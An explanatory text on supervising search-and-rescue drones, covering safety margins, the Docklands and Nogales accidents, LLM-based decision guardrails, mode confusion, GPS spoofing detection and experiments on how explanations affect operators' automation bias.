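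A guard band is a margin kept inside a limit to allow for measurement error. Suppose the true clearance must stay above 10 metres and the vertical error may reach 6 metres, as it did in the example of the wood. The pilot should act when the display shows 16 metres, because the true clearance could already be down to 10. For a maximum, the pilot subtracts the guard band, so under a ceiling of 120 metres the pilot acts when the display shows 114.

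This guard band covers only measurement error. If the drone is sinking at 1 m/s and takes 6 seconds to respond, it loses another 6 metres, so the pilot has to start reacting at 22 metres. The pilot also has to add the height of any obstacles missing from the terrain model. Over an unmapped wood with 20-metre trees, the 16-metre limit becomes a displayed height of 36 metres above the ground.

It also matters whether 6 metres is the largest possible error or just a large one. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 metres, the display will read more than 6 metres too high about one time in 44. With a 9-metre guard band, the pilot would act at 19 metres, and the display would read too high by more than the band about one time in 740.

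### A set of limits for the search drone

The table gives an example set of limits with invented values. Operators would take real values from the drone's manual, the flight approval and their own tests.

| Limit | What the pilot sees | Act at | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of flight area | Icon and boundary on the map | The line, 64 m inside the outer boundary | Hold, then fly back in |
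| Lowest clearance | Height above the terrain model, less any known trees | 16 m, or 22 m if sinking at 1 m/s | Stop the descent and climb |
| Greatest height | Height above ground | 114 m, for a ceiling of 120 m | Stop the climb and descend |
| Separation from a second drone | Distance between the icons | 30 m, to keep a true 20 m | Hold one drone, move the other away |
| Wind | Wind speed estimated by the drone | 9 m/s, for a drone rated to 12 m/s | End the search and return |
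| Battery | Charge remaining | 48%, when 2 km out with a 4 m/s headwind home | Return |
| Radio link | Time since the last telemetry | 3 s | Send no new route and prepare for a lost link |
| Position quality | HDOP | 2 | Climb and stop the low passes |

The separation limit has a guard band of 10 metres because each icon may be 5 metres from its drone's true position. This band suits drones that are hovering or moving slowly, but two drones flying towards each other need more room so that both can react and brake.

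The battery limit changes during the flight. Suppose a full battery lasts 25 minutes, so each minute uses 4%. Flying at 8 m/s through the air against a 4 m/s wind, the drone moves at 4 m/s over the ground and needs 8.3 minutes to cover 2 kilometres. That uses 33% of the battery, and adding a 15% reserve brings the limit to 48%, compared with 32% in still air.

If the satellite signals are accurate to within 2.5 metres, a horizontal dilution of precision (HDOP) of 2 roughly doubles the position error to 5 metres, the most the boundary calculation allowed for. At an HDOP of 4, the error is roughly 10 metres, so the contingency area is too narrow and the separation limit too small.

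The link limit is different because the pilot can do very little once it is passed. The onboard lost-link procedure then has to take over, say after 10 seconds, so the pilot must load and check it before take-off.

### What wide margins cost

Wider margins leave the drone less space to work in. If an operator has permission to fly over a square field 400 metres on a side, a contingency area 132.5 metres wide along each edge leaves a flight area 135 metres on a side, or 11% of the field. (This ignores the ground buffer for simplicity.) Slowing the drone to 8 m/s would raise that share to 46%. Slowing down is often better than giving up the search or assuming, unrealistically, that the pilot can react in two seconds.

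Flying higher also has drawbacks, because the drone sees the missing person in less detail and locates them less accurately. If ordinary bumps in the terrain often trigger a limit, the pilot repeatedly has to deal with harmless interruptions. Under SORA, the number of people living beneath the zones also affects how strict the requirements are, so an oversized buffer that includes a few houses may make approval harder to get.

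Perhaps the worst outcome is a margin that looks right in the plan but does not fit the site, because a crew under pressure will be tempted to reduce it. That happened at Docklands, although a different limit caused the accident.

### The Docklands drone show

On the evening of 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 small drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne and lost 427 of them in the water. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, attributes the loss to wind. The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 m/s.

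The crew measured the wind at ground level with a handheld meter. They read 7 m/s forty minutes before launch, then 5.5, then 6 with a momentary gust of 15, and 7 again at 18:17, the last reading before the 18:30 launch. The forecast for an airport 11 kilometres away was about 9 m/s with gusts of 14. The pilot pointed out that nobody had measured the wind at show height, and the copilot replied that they only had to get the drones off the ground and over the dock. The pilot launched after answering "terrified" to the final checklist question, which was about how confident the pilot was.

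The operator's wind plan originally set the launch limit at 7.2 m/s, which left a guard band of 0.8 m/s below the manufacturer's limit. A revision five weeks before the show raised the launch limit to 7.9 m/s and cut the guard band to 0.1 m/s. The last ground reading was within both launch limits, so the more serious weakness was measuring the wind at ground level instead of at height. The revised plan also allowed the crew to send up a single drone to test the wind there, but the pilot didn't know this and the crew's checklists didn't mention it.

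Ten seconds after the launch command, the ground station showed a wind speed of 8 m/s. Ten seconds later, it showed 9.9 m/s and errors for 85 drones. The wind readout was in the top right corner of the screen throughout, but neither the pilot nor the copilot knew it existed. A software update had added it that year, and the operator gave no formal training on the update. The readout also produced no alert when the wind passed the limit.

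The crew saw the error messages. The ones that investigators could identify at that point meant a drone was more than 0.8 metres from its planned position. The software coloured these blue, for monitoring only, and the instructions were to intervene only if the distance kept growing. That is sensible for a single drone, but when dozens drift at once, the drift probably has a common cause. The copilot called out more than 50 such errors at 18:30:42, and 29 seconds later the swarm set off automatically over the harbour. A rule against leaving the launch area with more than, say, 25 drones out of position would have given the pilot nearly half a minute to stop the show.

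Over the harbour, the displayed wind rose to 18.5 m/s within 40 seconds. Drones from the upper layers fell into the lower ones. The pilot's first command to hold position failed because no drones had been selected, and the second got through five seconds later. But the motors were too weak to hold position in that wind, and most of the drones sank into the water while the screen still showed them as holding. The first action planned for when a limit is passed has to be one that the drone can still carry out at that point.

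The pilot had already relaxed the space limits before launch. To clear a boat's mast, the pilot raised the show to 126 metres, above the permitted 120. The exclusion zone should have been at least 70 metres wide, but a public jetty was too close, so the pilot settled for 47 to 54 metres. ATSB found that these breaches did not contribute to the accident. It also calculated that wind at twice the limit would have required a zone more than 100 metres wide, so the 70-metre minimum was valid only if someone enforced the wind limit.

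The crew were under pressure when they overlooked the wind. They had a 15-minute harbour closure that nobody would move, a client waiting for an answer, and a late change to the show that took up 18 of the last 30 minutes. The operator has since introduced test flights at show height and several points in the launch sequence at which the crew must decide whether to continue. The ATSB recommended an active wind alert, but did not list the missing alert as a cause because it could not tell whether one would have worked on a crew unaware of the readout.

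A different operator lost 89 drones at a show over Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026. ATSB (2026) lists the investigation as active and gives no cause so far.

### Limits that the software enforces

Software can monitor a limit continuously, even when the pilot is distracted. The simplest example is a geofence, a boundary stored on the drone. The drone compares its estimated position with the boundary and acts when it crosses. The Docklands drones were programmed to turn back at the fence and to shut off their motors if they did not get back inside. If a geofence triggers braking within half a second, the drone flying at 15 m/s needs 50 metres of contingency area instead of 132.5. That raises the usable share of the 400-metre field from 11% to 56%.

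Run-time assurance uses a small, thoroughly tested program to monitor a more complicated one and hand control to a simple backup before the drone leaves its safe region. This is useful when the main software relies on machine learning and engineers cannot test everything it might do. The monitor can also recalculate the limit as conditions change. For example, if a drone needs only 12 metres to stop at 5 m/s, the monitor can let it fly much closer to the boundary than a fixed line drawn for 15 m/s would.

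Neither method corrects a wrong input. If the position a geofence relies on is off by 5 metres, the geofence will be too. An automatic action can also be wrong for the mission. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a drone that has found someone overboard with no rescuer nearby. Returning home on a low battery would mean abandoning the person, so the design disables the return and lets the drone land in the water as a beacon, unless a human overrides this.

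### Checking what the drone decides to do

A drone can obey every physical limit while searching the wrong side of a valley. This is now a practical concern because researchers use large language models to interpret what drones find. In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) describe how the Notre Dame group told a model that a missing cyclist had been riding a red bike, and asked twice whether a damaged blue bike was relevant. The model answered yes once and no once.

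Their system, released in May 2025, keeps a running probability for each of five search strategies, such as following trails or searching waterways. The first guardrail depends on how evenly the probability is spread, which they measure by entropy. Divided by its maximum, entropy is

H = −(Σ p log p)/log n

for n options with probabilities p. It runs from 0, when one option is certain, to 1, when all are equally likely. In one of their examples a strategy has 65% of the probability, which gives an H of 0.69. A drone may then act within that strategy or switch to it, but needs a person's approval to switch away. In the other example, four strategies have between 21% and 23% each, and H is 0.99. The drone may then move among those four and only has to notify the person.

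So the drone has more freedom when the model's confidence is lower. There is a case for this, because if four strategies look equally good, switching between them loses little. But this is also when a local rescuer's knowledge could help most.

A second guardrail compares a task's expected value with the time and other resources it would take. A drone may make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree without approval, but a task that needs far more resources is queued for a person or the central planner to review. The third uses language models as safety, ethics and regulation advisers, and refers the decision to a person if their advice cannot be reconciled. These models may well make the same mistakes as the model they check. A conventional safety envelope, with hard limits on height, range and battery, applies regardless of the language models' output.

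In the simulated mission the team describes, seven drones searched for a lost girl. One found a red hat by a lake, the system prompted a person to approve a switch to searching the water, and a drone then found the girl on the shore. The test shows that the parts work together, but it gives no error rate, and the team set many of the probabilities by hand. Each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds, so checks of this kind can help decide where to search but are too slow to stop a drone from hitting a hillside.

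In *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, a follow-up that first appeared in October 2025, Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) move the check outside the language model. They argue that a model reviewing its own plan can repeat its original error. Their cognition envelope contains a separate map of where the missing person might be, based on how far the person could have walked in the time available and how strongly features such as trails and shorelines attract lost people. A second component checks how much time and power the plan would use.

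When the language model proposes an area to search, the envelope calculates the area's rank among all the candidates and its probability score as a fraction of the best candidate's. Both numbers are needed because an area can rank second and still be fifty times less likely than the first. If both are high enough, the drone may go ahead. If at least one passes a lower threshold, a person reviews the plan. Otherwise the envelope rejects it. As the map becomes less certain, the thresholds for both review and acceptance loosen. The looser review thresholds are meant to send more plans to people, but the number may not rise, because the looser acceptance thresholds can let more plans through without review.

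The team ran 350 test cases built on ten search scenarios, half of them based on real searches. The language model, GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, classified the relevance of clues correctly in 57 of 60 cases. It missed one clue behind a passing bird and did not identify campfire smoke as significant. For clues in places the person could plausibly have reached, 53% of the resulting plans passed the envelope's checks, 43% were sent to a person and 5% were rejected. For clues in remote places, 26% passed, 30% were sent to a person and 44% were rejected.

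The envelope was evidently stricter about implausible places. But these percentages show how often it approved a plan, not how often it was right to. Approvals rose in both groups when the team first updated the map with the new clue, and that update depends on the language model judging the clue relevant. A wrong judgement could therefore raise the probability around a worthless clue and make the envelope more likely to approve the plan based on it. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues acknowledge that shared evidence can cause confirmation bias. They had not yet flown the system or compared it with a model that reviews its own plans. They also did not measure how well people decide when the envelope refers a doubtful plan to them, which happened more than 40% of the time in the first group.

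## Working out what the drone is doing from the ground

Once the drone is flying, the pilot has to keep comparing its behaviour with the plan and the limits. The pilot can check the flight mode, the path on the map, the video and the alerts, and can sometimes see or hear the drone, but each of these cues is incomplete.

### What each cue shows

The screen usually shows the flight mode in a word or two. If it changes from "search" to "return", the pilot knows why the drone has turned round halfway along its line, but not what triggered the change, which could be a low battery, a weak radio link or a button pressed by mistake. The label also doesn't describe everything the drone will do. One pilot told Hobbs about putting an aircraft into a holding pattern, only for it to turn the opposite way from the one intended. The pilot took over and tried again, and the aircraft did the same thing.

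The map normally shows the planned route and a tail marking where the drone has just been. The pilot can tell from a gap between the two that the drone isn't following the plan, perhaps because the wind is too strong. But if the software has changed the route and the map shows only the new one, the drone will appear to be on course, even though nobody on the ground chose that course.

The video is especially valuable because the camera films from wherever the drone really is. But its narrow view can leave out the slope ahead, and the picture arrives late. With a delay of half a second, a drone flying at 8 metres a second is 4 metres past the place shown in the picture. Some pilots told Hobbs they treat a "snowy" picture as a warning that the radio link is about to fail. A digital picture may freeze instead, and over plain grass a frozen picture looks much like the view from a hovering drone.

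Searching the video for a missing person also makes it harder to watch for signs of trouble. Ray, Singer and Ahmed (2022), in *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety*, reviewed 114 incidents in which a rescue team in Boulder, Colorado, used drones. They found that it was hard for one person to fly low over distant, rugged ground and scan the video at the same time, so a second person often watches the video.

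Alerts cover only the problems that designers anticipated, so the absence of an alert does not prove that the drone is behaving safely. When an alert does sound, it may not identify the problem, because some ground stations use the same tone for several faults. Ordinary readouts can be just as hard to interpret. One of Hobbs's pilots had to write down the pitch and roll figures to see which way they were heading.

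A pilot who can see or hear the drone has information that doesn't depend on telemetry. Near a small drone, the pilot can hear a change in its motors, but the sound fades with distance. The direction a drone is facing is also hard to judge by eye. Cleland-Huang and Agrawal (2020), in *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones*, warn that a pilot taking over a distant drone may not know which way it is facing, and so which way "forward" will send it.

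Lights on the drone could help a pilot on the ground work out what it is doing. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) describes a system that uses sounds and lights as well as a screen. Its developers tested it in two field trials. But a light that signals the flight mode would still depend on the drone's software, so it could not reveal an error in the software's estimate of the drone's state.

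### Why a false position looks like accurate flying

The map and the autopilot rely on the same position estimate. If that estimate is wrong by an amount b, then

estimated position = true position + b

The autopilot moves the drone until the estimated position matches the planned one, which leaves

true position = planned position − b

The icon therefore sits on the line whatever the value of b. A gap on the map means that the drone is not reaching the position it is aiming for, as when the wind pushed the Docklands drones out of place. The gap does not indicate whether that position is the right one.

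A sudden error is easier to catch than a gradual one. If the estimate jumps 6 metres east, the icon jumps off the line, then slides back as the autopilot responds. The drone moves off its route while the icon is returning, which is when the pilot may feel relieved. If the same error builds up at 0.1 metres a second, the autopilot compensates as it goes, and after a minute the drone is 6 metres off its route, although the icon has never visibly left the line. A slow drift in the altitude reading hides a change of height in the same way.

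Much of the research on this problem concerns GPS spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false satellite signals. According to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), most defences designed for a single drone ignore false offsets of up to about 10 metres because they look the same as ordinary satellite error. An offset of that size may be safe in open sky but dangerous beside a hillside. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) notes that, in crewed aircraft, a very good false signal sets off no alarm. The pilot then has to notice that a waypoint's coordinates, or the time taken to reach it, do not match the plan. Similar problems can occur without an attacker, as the Notre Dame team's near miss with the trees showed.

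### Independent checks

The best defence is to compare the map with something that does not depend on the position estimate. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, tested whether people can do this with video. They built a simulator in which the map showed each drone's reported position while the camera showed the view from its true position. Thirty-six people made 641 checks of whether the two matched.

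| What people compared | Share of checks | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Overall, about 17% of the answers were wrong. Using roads may not be a better method, despite its better score, because people chose their own method and probably used roads where the roads were distinctive. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, found no significant difference in correct detection between the strategies they identified. The simulator also prompted people to make the checks, whereas a pilot who is busy looking for a hiker might not think to make them. A wooded valley may also have no roads to compare.

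On the search flight, a practical routine would include four checks:

1. **Compare the video with landmarks.** Before take-off, the pilot picks a few fixed features on the route, such as a gate or a path junction. With the camera pointing straight down, each should pass through the middle of the picture as the icon crosses it on the map.
2. **Ask an observer.** Somebody standing to one side of the route can see how close the drone is to the trees. People judge altitude badly, so "Is it at least a tree's height above the wood?" is a better question than "How high is it?"
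3. **Use a second source of altitude.** A downward-pointing laser or radar measures the distance to whatever is actually below the drone. The pilot can compare this with the displayed height above the terrain model.
4. **Compare expected and actual power use.** If the battery should lose 4% a minute, it should be down by 20% after five minutes. A loss of 28% means that the motors are working harder than planned or the battery is in poor condition.

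The landmark check can reveal fairly small errors. From 40 metres up, a camera with a 74-degree view covers about 60 metres of ground, so a 5-metre position error would shift the gate by a twelfth of the picture's width. But a camera pointing 7 degrees off would do the same, so a pilot who sees a mismatch knows that something is wrong but not whether it is the drone's position or the camera angle.

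Other comparisons prove very little because the readings share a source. The icon, the tail, the coordinates and the distance to the boundary all come from one position estimate, so they will agree even when it is wrong. A second satellite receiver is useful if the first one breaks, but both may pick up the same reflections from the valley wall. An air-pressure sensor isn't affected by those reflections, but if changing weather lowers the pressure by one hectopascal, the drone will appear to have climbed about 8 metres. Most autopilots also blend air pressure into the displayed altitude, so the two readings are not fully independent.

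### One descent, several explanations

Mode confusion means believing that the drone is in one mode when it is in another, or misunderstanding what the current mode makes it do. It is an old problem in airliners, and it may be worse when the pilot is on the ground and cannot feel the aircraft change course. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues had 60 people each make 21 decisions during a simulated cargo flight in *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Operators' Accuracy and Confidence of Decisions*. Both pilots and video game players were more confident in their decisions when they left things to the aircraft than when they stepped in. This confidence may make people less inclined to check the mode.

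Suppose the search drone is flying at 40 metres and begins to sink at 1 metre a second without a command from the pilot. This could be a correct adaptation. Cleland-Huang and Agrawal describe drones that may choose their own height and speed, and fly lower and slower when visibility is poor. It could also be a fallback action, which is a prepared safe response such as landing when the battery is low. Or it could be a fault in the motors or the altitude reading.

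The most useful evidence is the target height (the height the software is directing the drone to reach), if the ground station displays it. The table compares this with the other cues.

| Evidence | Adaptation | Fallback action | Motor fault | False altitude reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight mode | Search | Return or land | Search, at least at first | Search |
| Target height | Falls | Falls | Stays at 40 m | Stays at 40 m |
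| Displayed height | Follows the target | Follows the target | Drops below the target | Stays near 40 m |
| Path | Same pattern, perhaps slower | Stops or leaves the pattern | May wobble or drift | Same pattern |
| Motor power | Slightly reduced | Slightly reduced | High or uneven | Slightly reduced |
| Likely trigger | Mist or fading light | Low battery or lost link | Damage or overheating | Sensor drift |

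In all four cases the ground gets closer in the video. If the ground slopes down, the drone may only be following the terrain, and objects below will stay about the same size.

A false altitude reading is the hardest to spot because the display shows no descent. If the drone has sunk from 40 metres to 35, objects in the picture look only 14% larger, which a pilot could easily miss if the change is gradual. A laser measurement would show the 5-metre drop immediately.

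These explanations can overlap, since a drone may carry out the right fallback action for the wrong reason. If a drone flies home for a new battery with more than 80% of its charge left, its mode, target height and path will all match a normal return, and only the battery reading will seem out of place. The drone might also send a written explanation, but that would rely on the same sensors.

The pilot has 18 seconds to work this out as the drone sinks at 1 metre a second from 40 metres to 22, the height at which the example limits require action. The pilot should then stop the descent even if the cause is still unclear. If the altitude reading is false, the display never reaches the limit, so the pilot has to act on information from the video, the laser or the observer.

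### What confused the firefighters

In *The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships* (2020), Agrawal, Abraham and colleagues looked for interface problems before building a complete system. In 2019, the Notre Dame researchers worked with the fire department in South Bend, Indiana, on a ground station for drones that search rivers. Fifteen emergency responders and ten researchers took part. In the later sessions, the researchers took firefighters through scenarios on a working prototype and asked them what was happening and what they wanted to be able to do.

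The team started from Endsley's eight "demons", common design faults that damage situational awareness. They left out two, fatigue and growing complexity, and added three from their own experience with drones.

| Fault | What it means | Example from the project |
|---|---|---|
| Attentional tunnelling | Fixing on one source of information | Firefighters said that once they found a victim, they would care about nothing else |
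| Misplaced salience | Prominent signals that confuse or distract | A blinking timer for a lost radio link puzzled them |
| Information overload | Too much on the screen | They could not follow rapidly changing coordinates |
| Out-of-the-loop syndrome | Losing track of an automated system | They stopped monitoring a drone after it flew off the map |
| Errant mental model | A wrong idea of how the system works | They asked if the person detector would work on infrared images |
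| Requisite memory trap | Having to remember too much | When a drone began to return, one asked "where is home?" |
| Misaligned controls (new) | The screen and the handheld controller disagree | A throttle in the wrong position had caused an earlier crash |
| Communication failure (new) | People or drones lose contact | They expected some radio messages to go astray |
| Enigmatic autonomy (new) | Unclear reasons or permissions | One asked why a drone was flying where it was |

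Because of these answers, the team added a marker for each drone's home, reserved bright red for sightings of a victim, and concluded that the map should show both the planned route and the recent path. The firefighters did not accept that tunnelling was a fault, since finding the victim was the whole purpose of the flight. So the team gave the job of watching the drones to a separate technical operator, which isn't possible when a pilot flies alone.

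The study shows what experienced people found unclear, but it did not measure whether the new design helped them fly more safely. The sessions took place indoors with a prototype, not during a real rescue, and Agrawal and colleagues left a proper test of out-of-the-loop problems to later field trials.

On a real flight, an operator left the throttle on the handheld controller all the way down before take-off. This made no difference while the software was flying, but when the operator took over, the drone responded to the throttle and fell 30 metres to the ground. The pilot therefore has to know the state of both the drone and the controls on the ground.

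### The Nogales crash

A Predator B, a much larger aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan, crashed for a similar reason on 25 April 2006 during a night patrol of the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the sequence of events.

The ground station had two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Each had a "condition lever", whose function depended on which console controlled the aircraft. On the pilot's console, the forward position kept fuel flowing to the engine and the middle position shut it off. On the camera operator's console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the operator normally left it in the middle.

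Shortly after 3 a.m., the lower screen on the pilot's console went blank, then came back with frozen telemetry. The pilot decided to fly from the camera console instead. The checklist required the crew to match the levers on the two consoles first, and to have a pilot in each seat. The pilot was in a hurry, did not use the checklist and left the camera console's lever in the middle position. When control passed to that console at 03:32:57, the lever's position cut off the fuel.

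An engine-out warning appeared on a lower display four seconds later. The pilot noticed the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. An alarm sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault. A technician thought it meant they had lost the backup satellite link. That link did shut down, because the aircraft switched off equipment to save its battery once the engine had stopped. The technician may well have mistaken a consequence of the engine failure for the whole problem.

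According to the technician, the pilot said that the second console had locked up too. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, explains that this was easy to believe because the console's main display was probably blank, as the camera operator did not normally need flight data there. Recorded telemetry showed that the console was working. The letter adds that restarting the engine should have been possible if the pilot had recognised quickly that it had failed.

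The crew turned off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure. They expected it to climb to 15,000 feet and circle until they regained contact. Without engine power it could only glide, and it soon dropped too low for the radio link to reach it. It hit the ground within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody. Even with the engine running, the aircraft might have descended rather than climbed, because the pilot who set up the flight had entered a lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet.

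The investigators named the missed checklist and the absence of an instructor as probable causes. The agency required an instructor to be present for this pilot, who had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A but only 27 on the Predator B. The older console had no matching condition lever, and the training records included nothing about switching between consoles. The log listed 16 console lockups since December 2005, so the crew had good reason to suspect another.

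The lever was poorly designed, and people had been warned. In July 2004, a US Coast Guard crew had shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft in the same way, but managed to restart it. After Nogales, designers proposed blocking a transfer of control when the lever positions did not match. These consoles are no longer used, but other crews have made the same kind of mistake. Hobbs describes a parked aircraft that jumped over its wheel chocks when its crew passed control to a station with the power set at 80% and the brake off.

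### How a belief can survive the evidence

The perceptual-cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed in 1976, offers another way to explain such misreadings. A person's expectations, which Neisser called schemas, guide what they look at and what they do. Their actions bring in new information, which may change the expectations or seem to confirm them, and the cycle starts again.

In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues applied the model to a drone crash to find lessons for uncrewed ships. On 13 June 2018, a British military drone called Watchkeeper was landing by itself in a crosswind at West Wales Airport. It touched the runway, but its landing system did not register the contact. The system abandoned the landing, and the drone began to climb for another attempt while drifting over the grass beside the runway.

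The crew already expected a landing, and air traffic control had just reported a touchdown. They had seen drones wander from the centreline there before. When the video showed grass below, they concluded that the drone had landed and run off the runway. They knew from trials that it slowed down quickly on grass, so stopping the engine at once made sense to them. The software had already abandoned the landing when, four seconds later, the pilot gave the order to abandon it. Two seconds after that, the pilot cut the engine while the drone was 40 feet (12 metres) up. It glided across a road and hit a tree.

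The video was genuine, but the crew misread it. The camera was facing backwards to protect its lens, and the grass appeared to be standing still. Another display showed the correct flight mode, the climb and an alert that the software had abandoned the landing, but the alert was inconspicuous and the crew were watching the video. A video check can therefore fail too, if the pilot sees only what fits an existing belief.

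Lynch and colleagues drew a second version of the cycle to show what should have happened. After a real landing, the display would have moved on to "ground contact" and then "free roll". A pilot who looked for those words would have found them missing. The general method is to ask what else should be true if the current explanation is right, and then look for it.

The same method might have helped at Nogales. If the second console had frozen completely, its readings should have stopped changing, but the pilot had noticed the aircraft losing height. This was evidence that the console had not frozen completely, at least at that moment, and a reason to look at the engine readings.

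The model is more useful for explaining a mistake afterwards than for predicting one. Lynch and colleagues worked from the official accident report with four experts, so they had to infer much of what the crew believed. They suggest a more prominent alert, perhaps with a sound, but did not test whether it would have changed a decision the crew made in six seconds.

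## What explanations and confidence displays do for the pilot's judgement

The Watchkeeper crew overlooked an alert that told them what the software was doing. A more informative ground station might display the reason for each manoeuvre, or a figure for how likely the software is to be right. A good explanation saves the pilot from working out which of several causes led to a descent, but a wrong one may lead the pilot to stop checking.

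### What a display can show

Suppose the search drone's vision software detects mist, and the drone descends from 40 metres to 30 and slows from 8 metres a second to 5. The ground station could display any of five kinds of information.

| Information | Example | What the pilot still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Flying lower and slower" | Why |
| Reason | "Mist detected" | Whether there is any mist |
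| Predicted result | "Search will take 9 minutes longer" | What the prediction leaves out, such as tall trees |
| Confidence | "Mist: 70%" | Whether such reports are right 70% of the time |
| Raw evidence | The video frame | What to conclude from it |

Much of the research uses the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which a US Army team proposed in 2014. The model draws on Endsley's three levels of situational awareness (Bhaskara, 2017, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*). A level 1 display shows the machine's goals and actions, level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. Researchers call a display more transparent when it contains more of this information.

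Designers also have to decide when to show the information. They can show it all the time, when the pilot asks for it, or only when the software's confidence is low.

### The Notre Dame experiment

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) reports a test of explanations on a screen for supervising several drones. The researchers first showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 students on a drone software course. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all.

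The team then shortened the explanations. A label beside each drone's icon now named an event and the drone's action, such as mist and flying lower. A larger box, with video frames and details of the flight changes, appeared only when the drone's confidence was below a threshold.

To test the new design, the team recruited 78 people online who had no drone experience and seven experts who flew drones or worked on them. Each online participant watched one of five recordings, each about 90 seconds long, and each expert watched all five. The team froze each recording after a drone had explained an action, then asked the viewer what was going on, which is a standard way to measure situational awareness. The table gives the online participants' results, with workload on a scale of 0 to 100.

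| Recording | What happened | Details reported correctly | Median workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A drone mistook an object for a person | 23% | 66 |
| 2 | A drone correctly detected mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| 3 | One drone found a person and another wrongly reported mist, with short explanations | 39.5% | 86 |
| 4 | The same kinds of event, with detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
| 5 | One drone needed manual control and another changed its route, both correctly reported | 49% | 74 |

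More of the online participants understood both events and the drones' responses with short explanations (64%) than with detailed ones (48%). Only a quarter of those who saw the detailed version noticed that a drone had switched from searching to tracking. Six of the seven experts noticed both actions in the short version.

This comparison is fairly clean, because recordings 3 and 4 contained the same kinds of event, but it is small. If the participants were spread evenly, about 16 people saw each recording, and the gap between 64% and 48% is two or three people. Chance could easily produce that, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang report no significance test. They also discarded about 30 other participants, mostly for vague or irrelevant answers. Some of them may have answered vaguely because they had not understood the recording.

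Participants could understand a report without checking it. In recording 3, all seven experts confirmed from the video that a person was present, but only two realised there was no mist. About 20% of the online participants who saw two simultaneous events said they had looked at the video from both drones. In recording 1, five of the seven experts believed the drone that reported a person, although no one was there.

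### Whether explanations caused the bias

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment cannot establish this because every recording included an explanation.

The study's main evidence is that participants got 23% of the details right when the drone was wrong (recording 1) and 62.5% when it was right (recording 2). But the recordings also differed in what people had to recognise, which was an object on the ground in recording 1 and mist in recording 2. Ten of the 15 comments about the difficulty of recognising things in the video concerned recording 1. Somebody who cannot tell what a small shape is may well accept the drone's label for it, with or without an explanation. The experiment does show that people often accept a wrong report, even if they have years of experience with drones.

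A newer experiment includes the missing control group. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some background in AI to review 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only the software's verdicts. Another also had a dashboard of charts showing which data had influenced each verdict, and a third could question a language model that drew on the same analysis. The researchers recorded each person's decision before and after they used the display.

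| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Made the correct decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched to the software's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved people's decisions overall, but also made them more likely to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one. Anybody who agreed with the software every time would have scored 70%, which makes the improvement less impressive. If each decision was to agree or disagree, the averages imply that people with explanations accepted about 13 of the 14 correct verdicts, compared with 10 or 11 in the control group. All three groups accepted four or five of the six wrong verdicts. This is hard to reconcile with the steep fall in the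 last row of the table, but that row covers only a handful of alerts per person.

Explanations probably can increase automation bias, though Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence for this than Notre Dame does. However, their participants were reviewing incidents afterwards, with no drone in the air. Their significance tests also compare all three groups at once, so they do not show that conversation is worse than a dashboard.

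### Experiments in which transparency helped

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people commanded a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with help from a software agent. They made better decisions when they could see more of the agent's reasoning. Bhaskara reviewed this and four similar studies, and found that information about the agent's reasoning generally improved performance without adding to people's workload. Information about uncertainty raised trust in the Mercado experiment but not in another, and in a third it made people rate the system as less usable.

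In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes. Seeing the agent's reasons reduced their complacency, but further information that made the situation ambiguous increased it. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, and seeing the agent's reasons then made little difference.

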